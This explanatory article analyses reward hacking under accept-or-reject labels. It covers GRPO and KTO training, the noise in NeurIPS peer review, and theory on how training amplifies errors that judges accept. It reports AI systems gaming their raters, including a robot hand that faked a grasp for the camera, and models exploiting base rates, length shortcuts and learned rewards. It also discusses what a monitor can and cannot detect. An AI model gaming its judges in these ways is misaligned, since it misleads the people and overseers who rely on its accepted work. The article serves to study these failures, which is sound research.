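# Reward hacking of accept-or-reject judgements

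## Accept-or-reject labels and how models are trained on them

Reward hacking in machine learning occurs when the score a model is trained to raise goes up while the quality behind it falls or stops affecting the score. It takes a simple form when the score comes from yes-or-no verdicts. AI developers often collect such verdicts, for instance when a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs up or a programmer keeps a suggested edit. Scientific conferences also produce them when they accept or reject papers. These verdicts are easy to record, but they rest on opinion, so some undeserving work is accepted. A model trained on enough of them can come to produce such work more often, whether or not it intends to.

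An accept-or-reject label is a verdict on one piece of work, either 1 for accept or 0 for reject. The rater is the person whose judgement produces the label. The policy is the model being trained, which, given a prompt x, produces each possible output y with a certain probability. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, which here is either the label or a prediction of it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses two functions, each of which is either 0 or 1. R(x, y) is the judge's verdict on an output, and c(x, y) is whether the output does the task, so there are four possible cases.

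| | Judge accepts (R = 1) | Judge rejects (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Good work (c = 1) | Deserved accept | Good work turned away |
| Bad work (c = 0) | **Accepted error** | Deserved reject |

The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are bad. If a judge accepts 60 of 100 outputs and 15 of those 60 are bad, the acceptance rate is 60% and the hacked share is 25%. The average reward depends only on the acceptance rate, so training to raise it does not favor good accepted outputs over bad ones.

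### Verdicts that a program can check, and verdicts that rest on judgement

Some verdicts can be checked against an answer key. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a reasoning model on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases. A program compares the model's final answer with the known answer, or runs its code on the tests. The program can still accept faulty code, since code may pass every test and fail on an input the tests don't cover. But people can then add tests and recheck old outputs, because what the code should do doesn't depend on the checker.

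There is no answer key for whether a paper is "good enough". The reviewers' decision is usually the only one on record, and a second committee, which might well decide differently, would only add another opinion. Developers face the same problem when they test systems trained on human feedback. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that developers evaluate these systems with human approval, the same signal they trained them on, so a mistake missed in training tends to be missed in evaluation too.

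Moya and colleagues prove a stronger result about what a monitor can detect from the training record. If everything a judge accepts is good in one world, and some of what the same judge accepts is bad in another, the prompts, outputs, labels and model updates still follow the same probability distribution in both, because training receives only the judge's verdicts. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both worlds. Knowing that errors exist does not help to find them, because for any accepted output there is a possible truth, consistent with all the verdicts, under which the monitor labels that output wrongly at least half the time.

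The theorem covers program checkers as well as people. It also assumes that the monitor has no knowledge of its own, whereas a person who reads the outputs has some. The two kinds of verdict therefore differ in how much effort it takes to check them independently. Checking a sum takes almost none, while checking whether something is "good enough" takes another judgement, from a more careful judge.

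### From label to optimisation

Direct optimisation means changing a model, a prompt or a text specifically to raise the acceptance rate. The mildest form is best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model produces N outputs, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a judge only accepts or rejects, and that 10% of a model's outputs are good and accepted, 5% are errors and accepted, and the rest are rejected. If we draw sixteen outputs and pick at random among the accepted ones, at least one will be accepted about 93% of the time. A third of the picks will be errors, the same share as among accepted outputs from single draws. The user therefore gets good work in about 62% of cases and an accepted error in about 31%, both roughly six times the rate for a single draw.

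Graded scores can make matters worse, because the top score tends to go to the output the judge overrates most. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this on a simulated robot by adding errors to the simulator that scored its candidate movements. On one task, placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but their score in an accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. They picked that task because it shows the effect. Across all 60 test cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 with a faulty scorer still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with a perfect scorer.

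Changing the model itself takes far more verdicts. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek scored 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, or over five million answers. Human raters could not keep up with that, so where a program cannot check the work, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the rater's label and is then used in place of the rater. Casper and colleagues describe three steps in the usual procedure, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect human feedback on a sample of outputs, fit the reward model to that feedback, and train the original model to score well with the reward model.

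Much of this work uses comparisons, in which the rater says which of two outputs is better, but some uses verdicts on single outputs. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs and its safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A reward model inherits the rater's mistakes and adds its own, often by relying on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the label is meant to measure. Response length is a common shortcut, so DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected responses in its helpfulness data at comparable lengths.

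Reinforcement learning uses these verdicts in a repeated cycle. The policy produces outputs, each output receives a reward, the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded outputs more probable, and the updated policy produces the next batch. With an accept-or-reject label, the reward arrives only once the output is complete. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this an outcome-level reward. It carries no information about which part of the output earned it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score.

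A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares several answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less so. Suppose the judge accepts four of sixteen answers, the group size DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the judge accepts only one, that answer gets +3.87 and the others −0.26. If it accepts all or none, the rewards are equal and the prompt yields no preference.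 Training therefore pushes harder towards an accepted answer when fewer answers in its group are accepted, and on a difficult prompt that answer may be an accepted error. GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which limits how far the policy moves but applies equally to drift towards good work and drift towards accepted errors.

DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. In a later training stage, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Such exploitation is a greater concern in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection because, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point.

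Users' clicks raise a different difficulty, since they come one at a time: the person who presses thumbs down on an answer has usually seen no alternative to it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such unpaired labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who described how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO needs no separate reward model. For each stored output it computes

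r = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

which measures how much more probable the output is under the policy π than under a reference copy π_ref. It then compares r with a baseline z₀, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. A thumbs-up output contributes the value σ(β(r − z₀)) and a thumbs-down output contributes σ(β(z₀ − r)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β sets how soon it flattens. Training raises the total, with weights that can make up for a shortage of either kind of label.

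Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it matched or beat a leading method that learns from pairs. With one model, it stayed ahead even after they discarded 90% of the thumbs-up examples. Because the curve flattens at both ends, examples that are very improbable under the policy have little effect on training, which gives some protection against stray clicks. This does not protect against errors that raters regularly approve, because KTO trains the model towards them like any other desirable output.

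Another method rewrites the text and leaves every model unchanged. A program, often another language model, drafts variants of a prompt or a paper, submits each to the judge, and keeps the one that does best. This is best-of-N selection repeated over many rounds, with each round starting from the previous winner. Small wording changes that happen to suit the judge accumulate over the rounds. The search requires only the judge's verdicts.

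### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. In words, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. In symbols, let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

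J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

For an accept-or-reject label, J₂ is the acceptance rate and J₁ is the rate of good work. Suppose one model gets 50 of every 100 outputs accepted, 45 of them good, and another gets 70 accepted, 40 of them good. The second model has a higher J₂ but a lower J₁, and one such pair of models is enough to make the label hackable.

This standard is hard for a label to meet. Skalse and colleagues show that if all stochastic policies are allowed, any two rewards are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Almost every real label is therefore hackable in this sense, meaning that optimising it could go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more informative test, under which a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a base policy.

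Suppose that, out of every 100 outputs, training raises the number of good ones accepted from 40 to 45 and the number of bad ones accepted from 5 to 40. Neither definition counts this as hacking, because true performance has risen, yet nearly half of what the judge accepts is now bad. Wang and colleagues use a wider sense, in which a model raises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended goal. This sense is more useful for verdicts that rest on opinion, because a person who relies on the judge sees only the accepted outputs.

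*Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes an early case from joint work with DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip closer to the goal, so the labels were comparisons rather than accept-or-reject judgements. A reward model learned from these choices, and the robot learned from the reward model. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen. The raters were misled because the flat image did not give them the depth they needed. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge distance.

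### Two roles: the model under judgement and the model that judges

The robot hand gamed the raters who judged its behaviour, and they approved of something false. A model can also be trained as the judge. An AI reviewer is a language model that judges research papers, and an AI grader is one that judges any other kind of output. Developers often train such models on past human verdicts, treating each label as the correct answer.

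In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. In the variants that used reinforcement learning, a prediction earned 0.8 for matching the conference's decision and 0.2 for following the required format. A model can earn most of that reward without assessing the paper. If a conference accepts 26% of its submissions, a model that always answers "reject" in the proper format earns an average of 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2, or about 0.79, by exploiting the base rate (the share of papers accepted). Konan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, which lowers the average reward for this strategy to 0.6. They also removed author names and the formatting of final published versions, which would have revealed the decision.

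A model can game its labels even if they are all correct, whereas gaming a judge requires the judge to make a mistake. For example, an AI reviewer trained on correct conference decisions could still match most of them for reasons unrelated to the quality of the papers. Both problems occur together when a developer uses such a reviewer's verdicts as the reward for a model that writes papers. The writing model can then learn to exploit any shortcut the reviewer has picked up.

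## Noise and bias in human decisions

An AI reviewer that learns from conference decisions is given each one as a single 0 (reject) or 1 (accept). In the usual process, as Konan and colleagues describe it, three or four reviewers write reviews, the authors reply and often revise the paper, the reviewers may change their minds, and a senior reviewer weighs up the discussion before the conference accepts or rejects. The label leaves out the reviewers' scores and reasons. A paper with an incorrect proof gets the same 0 as a sound paper that just missed the cut, and a paper that every reviewer admired gets the same 1 as one that was narrowly accepted after a long argument.

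A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. If a conference accepts 26% of papers, each label carries about 0.83 bits on average, because rejection is more likely and therefore less informative. Some of that information reflects which reviewers the paper happened to get rather than the paper itself. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured this effect by having two committees judge the same papers.

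### Two committees, the same papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back on the first experiment, which they ran in 2014 as the conference's programme chairs. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers at random into two committees, and had both committees review each chosen paper. Authors replied to each committee separately. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

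The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that they duplicated 882 papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair, the senior reviewer who runs the discussion and recommends a decision. They did not tell the committees that a second copy existed.

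| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepts that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. The last row caused most of the debate in 2014, and the organisers of the second experiment also concluded in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran the review again.

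Much of the disagreement concerned papers near the acceptance threshold. Area chairs in 2021 could mark a decision as one that might move up or down, and excluding the disagreements that such a move would explain lowers the rate from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the senior reviewers about the 203 papers on which the committees had split, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they thought their own committee was right, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right.

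Some splits had a more serious cause, because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, citing a "fatal flaw". These are about as close as peer review comes to confirmed mistaken acceptances, and the conference might well have published them if a second committee had not reviewed them.

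A stricter conference would not have been more consistent. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers its committees picked for talks, one set of committees would have accepted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25. Only 3 papers would have been accepted by both, which is barely better than chance.

One weakness of the 2021 figures is that some authors put more work into answering whichever committee seemed friendlier. For 50 papers, they left comments only on the copy with the higher average score. This may have made the two committees disagree more. It may also explain why the acceptance rate was 22.7% for the duplicated papers but 25.8% for the others still under review.

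Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to individual reviewers. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where fᵢ is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, bⱼ is the reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and εᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. In about 6,000 scores from 2014, the three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, then, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that the other reviewers didn't share.

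### The best possible prediction

From these experiments one can estimate how well anyone could predict a decision from the paper alone. Konan and colleagues do it as follows. Let p be the chance that a randomly drawn committee accepts a given paper, and let E[·] stand for the average over all papers. They take the acceptance rate as 26%, so E[p] = 0.26. Two committees disagree about a paper with probability 2p(1 − p), since either one may be the committee that accepts. The observed rate of disagreement then gives

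E[2p(1 − p)] = 2E[p] − 2E[p²] = 0.23,

E[p²] = (0.52 − 0.23) / 2 = 0.145.

The last number is the share of papers that both committees would accept. They then assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve that matches both averages is Beta(0.39, 1.10). Under this curve, about 43% of papers have less than a 10% chance of acceptance and about 21% have a better than even chance, but only about 3% have a chance above 90%.

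Cortes and Lawrence reached a similar conclusion using citation counts. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with how often other researchers cited the paper over the next seven years. The scores did correlate with citations for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers span a narrower range of scores, which by itself weakens any correlation.

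Someone who knew each paper's exact probability of acceptance, p, would predict "accept" whenever p was above one half. Averaged over the curve, those predictions would be right 83.3% of the time, only nine percentage points more than the 74% from always answering "reject". On a test with equal numbers of accepts and rejects, the best rule is to predict "accept" whenever p is above 0.26, which gives 80.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for a constant answer. Under the same curve, only about 0.3 of the label's 0.83 bits of information depend on the paper, and the rest depend on which committee was drawn.

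Two more results follow from the same averages. Given that one committee has accepted a paper, the chance that a second would also accept it is

E[p²] / E[p] = 0.145 / 0.26 ≈ 56%,

and the average chance of at least one acceptance in two independent tries is

2E[p] − E[p²] = 0.52 − 0.145 = 37.5%,

up from 26% for a single try.

All of this assumes that each paper has a fixed p, that the committees decide independently, and that neither the paper nor the standard changes between tries. In practice, authors revise a rejected paper or send it to a conference with a different standard. The 56% and the 37.5% don't depend on the shape of the curve, but the ceiling on accuracy does. Suppose 46% of papers had an even chance of acceptance, 3% were certain to be accepted and 51% were certain to be rejected. The acceptance rate would still be 26% and the disagreement 23%, but the best predictor would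 be right only 77% of the time. That is the lowest ceiling consistent with those two rates, and no shape could raise it above 88.5%. Konan and colleagues accordingly use their 80.2% as a soft reference point.

The inputs are also slightly mismatched. The 26% is close to the 2021 conference's overall acceptance rate, but the 23% comes from the duplicated papers, of which the committees accepted 22.7%. Counting directly from those papers gives a 49% chance of a second acceptance and a 34% chance of at least one acceptance in two tries. Refitting the curve at 22.7% leaves the limit on prediction at about 83%, so the mismatch mainly affects the odds of acceptance.

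### What noise and bias each offer an optimiser

Noise is the part of a decision that would average out if many committees judged the same paper. Bias is the consistent gap that would remain between the average verdict and the one the paper's quality deserves. The NeurIPS experiments measured only noise. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate this with an imaginary conference whose committees choose papers by the number of references. Those committees would always agree with each other, even though their decisions would be wrong.

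When decisions are noisy, submitting a paper again improves its chance of being accepted at least once. If the chance on each independent try is p, a second try adds p(1 − p), which is largest for borderline work. A paper with a 50% chance goes up to 75%, while one with a 5% chance only reaches about 10%. Under the fitted curve, five independent tries would give the average paper a 53% chance of at least one acceptance. Authors seem to understand this. In 2021, after seeing their first reviews, authors outside the experiment withdrew their papers at a rate 45% higher than authors inside it. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that authors in the experiment withdrew less often because they had two chances of acceptance.

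Noise gives an optimiser no information about what to change. If a careless reviewer accepts a bad paper for reasons unrelated to its content, that label pushes a model trained on it in an arbitrary direction. Over many labels these pushes tend to cancel, so they slow learning without steering it.

Unlike noise, a bias in the decisions steers a model trained on them. Suppose that, among papers of equal quality, those with twenty extra references were accepted five percentage points more often. Nobody would notice this in a single decision, where the effect would be small compared with the noise, but it would be easy to detect over tens of thousands of labels. Adding references is also far easier than doing better research. A second committee with the same bias would not correct the problem. Cortes and Lawrence observe that inconsistency can even be useful here, because variation between committees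 may keep one kind of paper from being disadvantaged every time.

### Length, references and figures

Before training any large model, Konan and colleagues looked for features that might reflect such a bias in real decisions. They used papers from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to fit a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. The features were things a program can count, such as words, figure references and sentence length. They left out author names, citations received and reviewers' ratings. The model predicted 61.1% of decisions correctly on data with equal numbers of accepts and rejects, and a similar model reached 62.5% on papers from a wider set of conferences.

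Length had by far the largest weight, at +0.47, so a paper one standard deviation longer than another, on a logarithmic scale, has about 1.6 times the odds of acceptance in the model if its other features are equal. Mentions of figures (+0.18) and appendices (+0.13) were also associated with acceptance, as was a rough count of dated references (+0.10). Long sentences were associated with rejection (−0.18). Self-promotional language had little weight, at +0.01 for the word "novel" and +0.02 for a list of flattering terms such as "outperform" and "impressive".

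None of this shows that length swayed reviewers. Longer papers may contain more experiments, and careful authors may both write more and do better work. The prospect of acceptance may also have led authors to write more. The ICLR files date from after authors had replied to their reviews, so some include material added in response, and authors who thought they had a chance may have added more. Showing that reviewers reward length itself would require an experiment that randomly assigns them padded or unpadded versions of the same papers.

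Padding a paper wins over human reviewers only if length itself affects their decisions. An AI reviewer trained on those decisions can learn the correlation between length and acceptance whatever its cause, and may then reward padding that no human reviewer would have rewarded. However, features such as length only partly predict the decisions. A predictor that uses them reaches 61% accuracy, against an estimated ceiling of 80%, and a model that Konan and colleagues trained on images of whole papers reached 68%.

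### Limited time and a partial view

The 1,474 NIPS reviewers in 2014 wrote about four reviews each and had three weeks to do so, according to *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (2015), a set of slides on the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores with less confidence. If haste makes reviewers more lenient, time pressure adds a bias towards acceptance as well as noise, though the late reviewers may have been more lenient to begin with.

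Reviewers also see only part of the work. They judge an experiment from its written description, much as the raters of OpenAI's robot hand judged a grasp from a flat image. They can see that a comparison is missing, but usually not that the code has a bug or that a run was selectively reported. With little time, a reviewer will probably catch the faults that are quick to see and miss those that take hours to check, such as the errors in proofs that only one NeurIPS committee found. An optimiser therefore gains more from fixing the obvious faults than the ones that are slow to check.

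Konan and colleagues cite estimates that language models had materially edited up to 17% of reviews, and that 27% of reviewers who received feedback from a language model revised their reviews in response. A model trained on recent decisions is therefore learning partly from the judgement of other models.

### TASTE: how far researchers agree about proposals

A smaller study shows how much noise a careful procedure can remove from human judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) was designed to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which required human judgements reliable enough to compare the models against. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements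 in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers here also had little time, about ten minutes per proposal. For every fifteen proposals, they had 90 minutes alone and another 60 minutes for discussion. In their first judgements, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the opposite pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Discussion alone did not fix this. Baig and colleagues report that agreement across all the judgements revised after discussion was 49%. It rose to 68% only among those in which researchers reported strong confidence, compared with 59% for strongly confident judgements before discussion. Discussion may have helped researchers learn which of their opinions deserved confidence, though 65 comparisons are too few to be sure.

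Recordings of the discussions suggest why agreement was hard to reach. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would help with both problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Careful researchers could still disagree about these however long they spent on the proposal.

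For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and had scored at least two points apart. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, and this left 92. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, by comparing scores drawn from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

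The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range of chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The comparison also favours the humans somewhat, since they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. Still, the models had their own biases. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the research question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. On 18 pairs, they did 17 points better when Baig and colleagues hid the question.

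Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different research questions.

TASTE uses comparisons, so its figures don't carry over directly to accept-or-reject labels. An accept-or-reject judge has to set a standard and apply it to every item, while someone comparing two proposals only has to decide which is better. When the same person scores both proposals, any tendency to be harsh or generous also largely cancels out.

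The filter also removed the cases that are hardest to judge. The 77% figure covers only confident preferences between proposals of visibly different quality. A conference or a grader has to judge the remaining cases too, and the figure for the unfiltered judgements was close to chance. Filtering also does not remove a bias that the researchers share. All ten came from two AI safety organisations. If they all overrated a certain style of proposal, their confident judgements would agree in favouring it, and a model trained to match those judgements would learn to treat that style as a sign of quality.

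## How training amplifies the mistakes a judge accepts

Choosing outputs by a judge's verdicts improves the work only if the judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. Let c be the share of outputs that are good, T the rate at which the judge accepts good outputs, and F the rate at which the judge accepts bad ones. Among the accepted outputs, the share of good ones is

cT / (cT + (1 − c)F),

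which is higher than c only if T is higher than F. Suppose half of 100 outputs are good, and the judge accepts 40% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. The judge then accepts 20 good outputs and 30 bad ones, so selection lowers the share of good work from 50% to 40%. Picking at random would have been better.

Selection multiplies the ratio of good to bad outputs by T/F. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, the ratio triples, so a half-good batch becomes 75% good. A second judge with the same rates and independent mistakes would triple the ratio again, making the batch 90% good. Asking the first judge again would change nothing if it always gives the same verdict on the same output, because every remaining output has already passed. During training, the same judge evaluates similar outputs thousands of times, so it matters whether its mistakes are random or repeated.

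### Random mistakes

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what GRPO does when the judge's mistakes are random. In their model, each answer to a prompt is either good or bad, and the judge accepts good answers with a fixed probability T and bad answers with a fixed probability F. Training drives the share of bad answers towards zero if T is greater than F, and towards one if T is less than F. If T and F are equal, the share drifts.

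They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly corrupting the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The results below are averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| T (good code accepted) | F (bad code accepted) | T − F | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
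| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model still improved when trained with a judge that accepted 70% of bad code, but training with a judge only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as T is higher than F, noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Their runs were too short to confirm this, since the noisy runs were still behind when they ended.

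The two rows with T − F = 0.3 suggest that accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work. However, the theory predicts the reverse in the long run, with bad answers dying out faster under a judge that never rejects good work. Longer runs would be needed to settle which mistake does more harm.

A judge's random mistakes do limited damage because their effects on training tend to cancel out, like the noise in conference decisions, but the effects don't cancel out when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

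### Repeated mistakes on a single prompt

Consider a judge who always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and an ideal training process that finds the best possible trade-off between acceptance and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits to Levine (2018):

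new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(R / β),

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because an accept-or-reject label gives every accepted answer the same reward, training multiplies all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor.

Suppose that on some prompt 30% of answers are good and accepted, 10% are accepted errors, and the judge rejects the remaining 60%. With β = 0.5, ideal training raises the good answers to 62% and the accepted errors to 21%. Users see about twice as many accepted errors, but also about twice as many good answers, so the hacked share stays at 25%. It would stay the same for any value of β, as it did in the earlier example of best-of-N selection.

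### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The hacked share can still rise across a whole set of prompts, because training can raise acceptance more on prompts where it starts low. Those are often the hard prompts, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, with the starting rates below, and training raises acceptance to 100% without changing the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong on each prompt.

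| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and accepted, before | 60% | 2% | 31% |
| Accepted errors, before | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Hacked share, before | 7.7% | 83.3% | 19.5% |
| Good and accepted, after | 92.3% | 16.7% | 54.5% |
| Accepted errors, after | 7.7% | 83.3% | 45.5% |
| Hacked share, after | 7.7% | 83.3% | 45.5% |

Acceptance rises by about half on the easy tasks, from 65%, and more than eightfold on the hard tasks, from 12%. Five in six of the accepted answers on the hard tasks are wrong. Although the model has improved at both kinds of task, nearly half of all accepted answers are now wrong, up from one in five. A penalty for drift only reduces the effect. With β = 0.5, acceptance reaches 72% and the hacked share reaches 34%.

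### How GRPO weights a rare acceptance

GRPO's scaling gives hard tasks extra influence. If the judge accepts a fraction m of the answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √((1 − m)/m). If it accepts only one of sixteen, that answer gets +3.87, as in the earlier example. If it accepts ten of the sixteen, which is typical of the easy tasks above, each accepted answer gets +0.77. A single accepted answer on a hard task therefore pushes the model five times as strongly as each accepted answer on an easy one.

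On the hard tasks above, 28% of groups of sixteen answers would contain exactly one that the judge accepted, and in five out of six of those groups that answer would be wrong. If the judge accepted it by chance, later verdicts will tend to undo the effect of rewarding it. But if the judge always accepts wrong answers of that kind, the next batch will contain more of them, and the judge will accept those too.

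Part of this influence comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the accepted answer in the hard group would get +0.94 and the ten in the easy group +0.375 each, so the total upward push from the hard group would be a quarter of that from the easy group, rather than half. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. They also point out that the proof that GRPO raises a model's success rate above its starting level holds for any yes-or-no reward. The proof therefore also applies to the rate at which a model gets errors accepted.

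### When good work declines

Ideal training keeps the hacked share on each prompt fixed, but real training takes many small steps and changes parameters that affect every answer. Moya and colleagues analyse this process as a gradient flow, in which the parameters always move in the direction that raises acceptance fastest.

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible answers: a good answer, an error the judge accepts and an error it rejects. The model has an adjustable score for each. Training raises the score of each accepted answer in proportion to its current probability, so the more probable of the two accepted answers pulls further ahead.

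Suppose the good answer starts at 20%, the error at 30% and the rejected answer at 50%. Under these equations, the good answer rises to about 28% when acceptance reaches 85%, then falls to 17% by the time acceptance reaches 99%. By then, the hacked share has grown from 60% to 83%. If the good answer had started at 30% and the error at 20%, the hacked share would have fallen from 40% to 17%.

Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all pattern among correct answers. The answer that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. Their calculation depends only on the rewards, so an error that the judge repeatedly accepts can displace other answers in the same way.

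For the general case, let p be the acceptance rate and q the hacked share, so that good accepted work makes up p(1 − q) of all outputs. As training proceeds, good work declines whenever

p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises).

The left side is the good work lost as errors make up more of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the good work gained from higher acceptance. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of outputs and 30% of those are errors. If acceptance rises by two percentage points and the error share by four, the loss is about 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points and the gain is only about 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Average reward rises, but good work falls by nearly two points. This is reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues' strict definition, even if it happens only briefly.

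### Hack bias and leakage

Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the model represents the different kinds of output. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change to the model's parameters makes good outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, respectively, more probable. If z is the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to good outputs, then

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

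Moya and colleagues call the last term "hack bias", and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so training reinforces them more strongly as that share grows.

The other term in the brackets is "leakage", which can help or hurt. If rejected essays are short, good ones are long, and accepted errors are longer still, a model that learns to prefer long essays moves further towards the errors than towards the good essays. If the accepted errors are shorter than the good essays, the leakage is negative and the same preference holds errors back.

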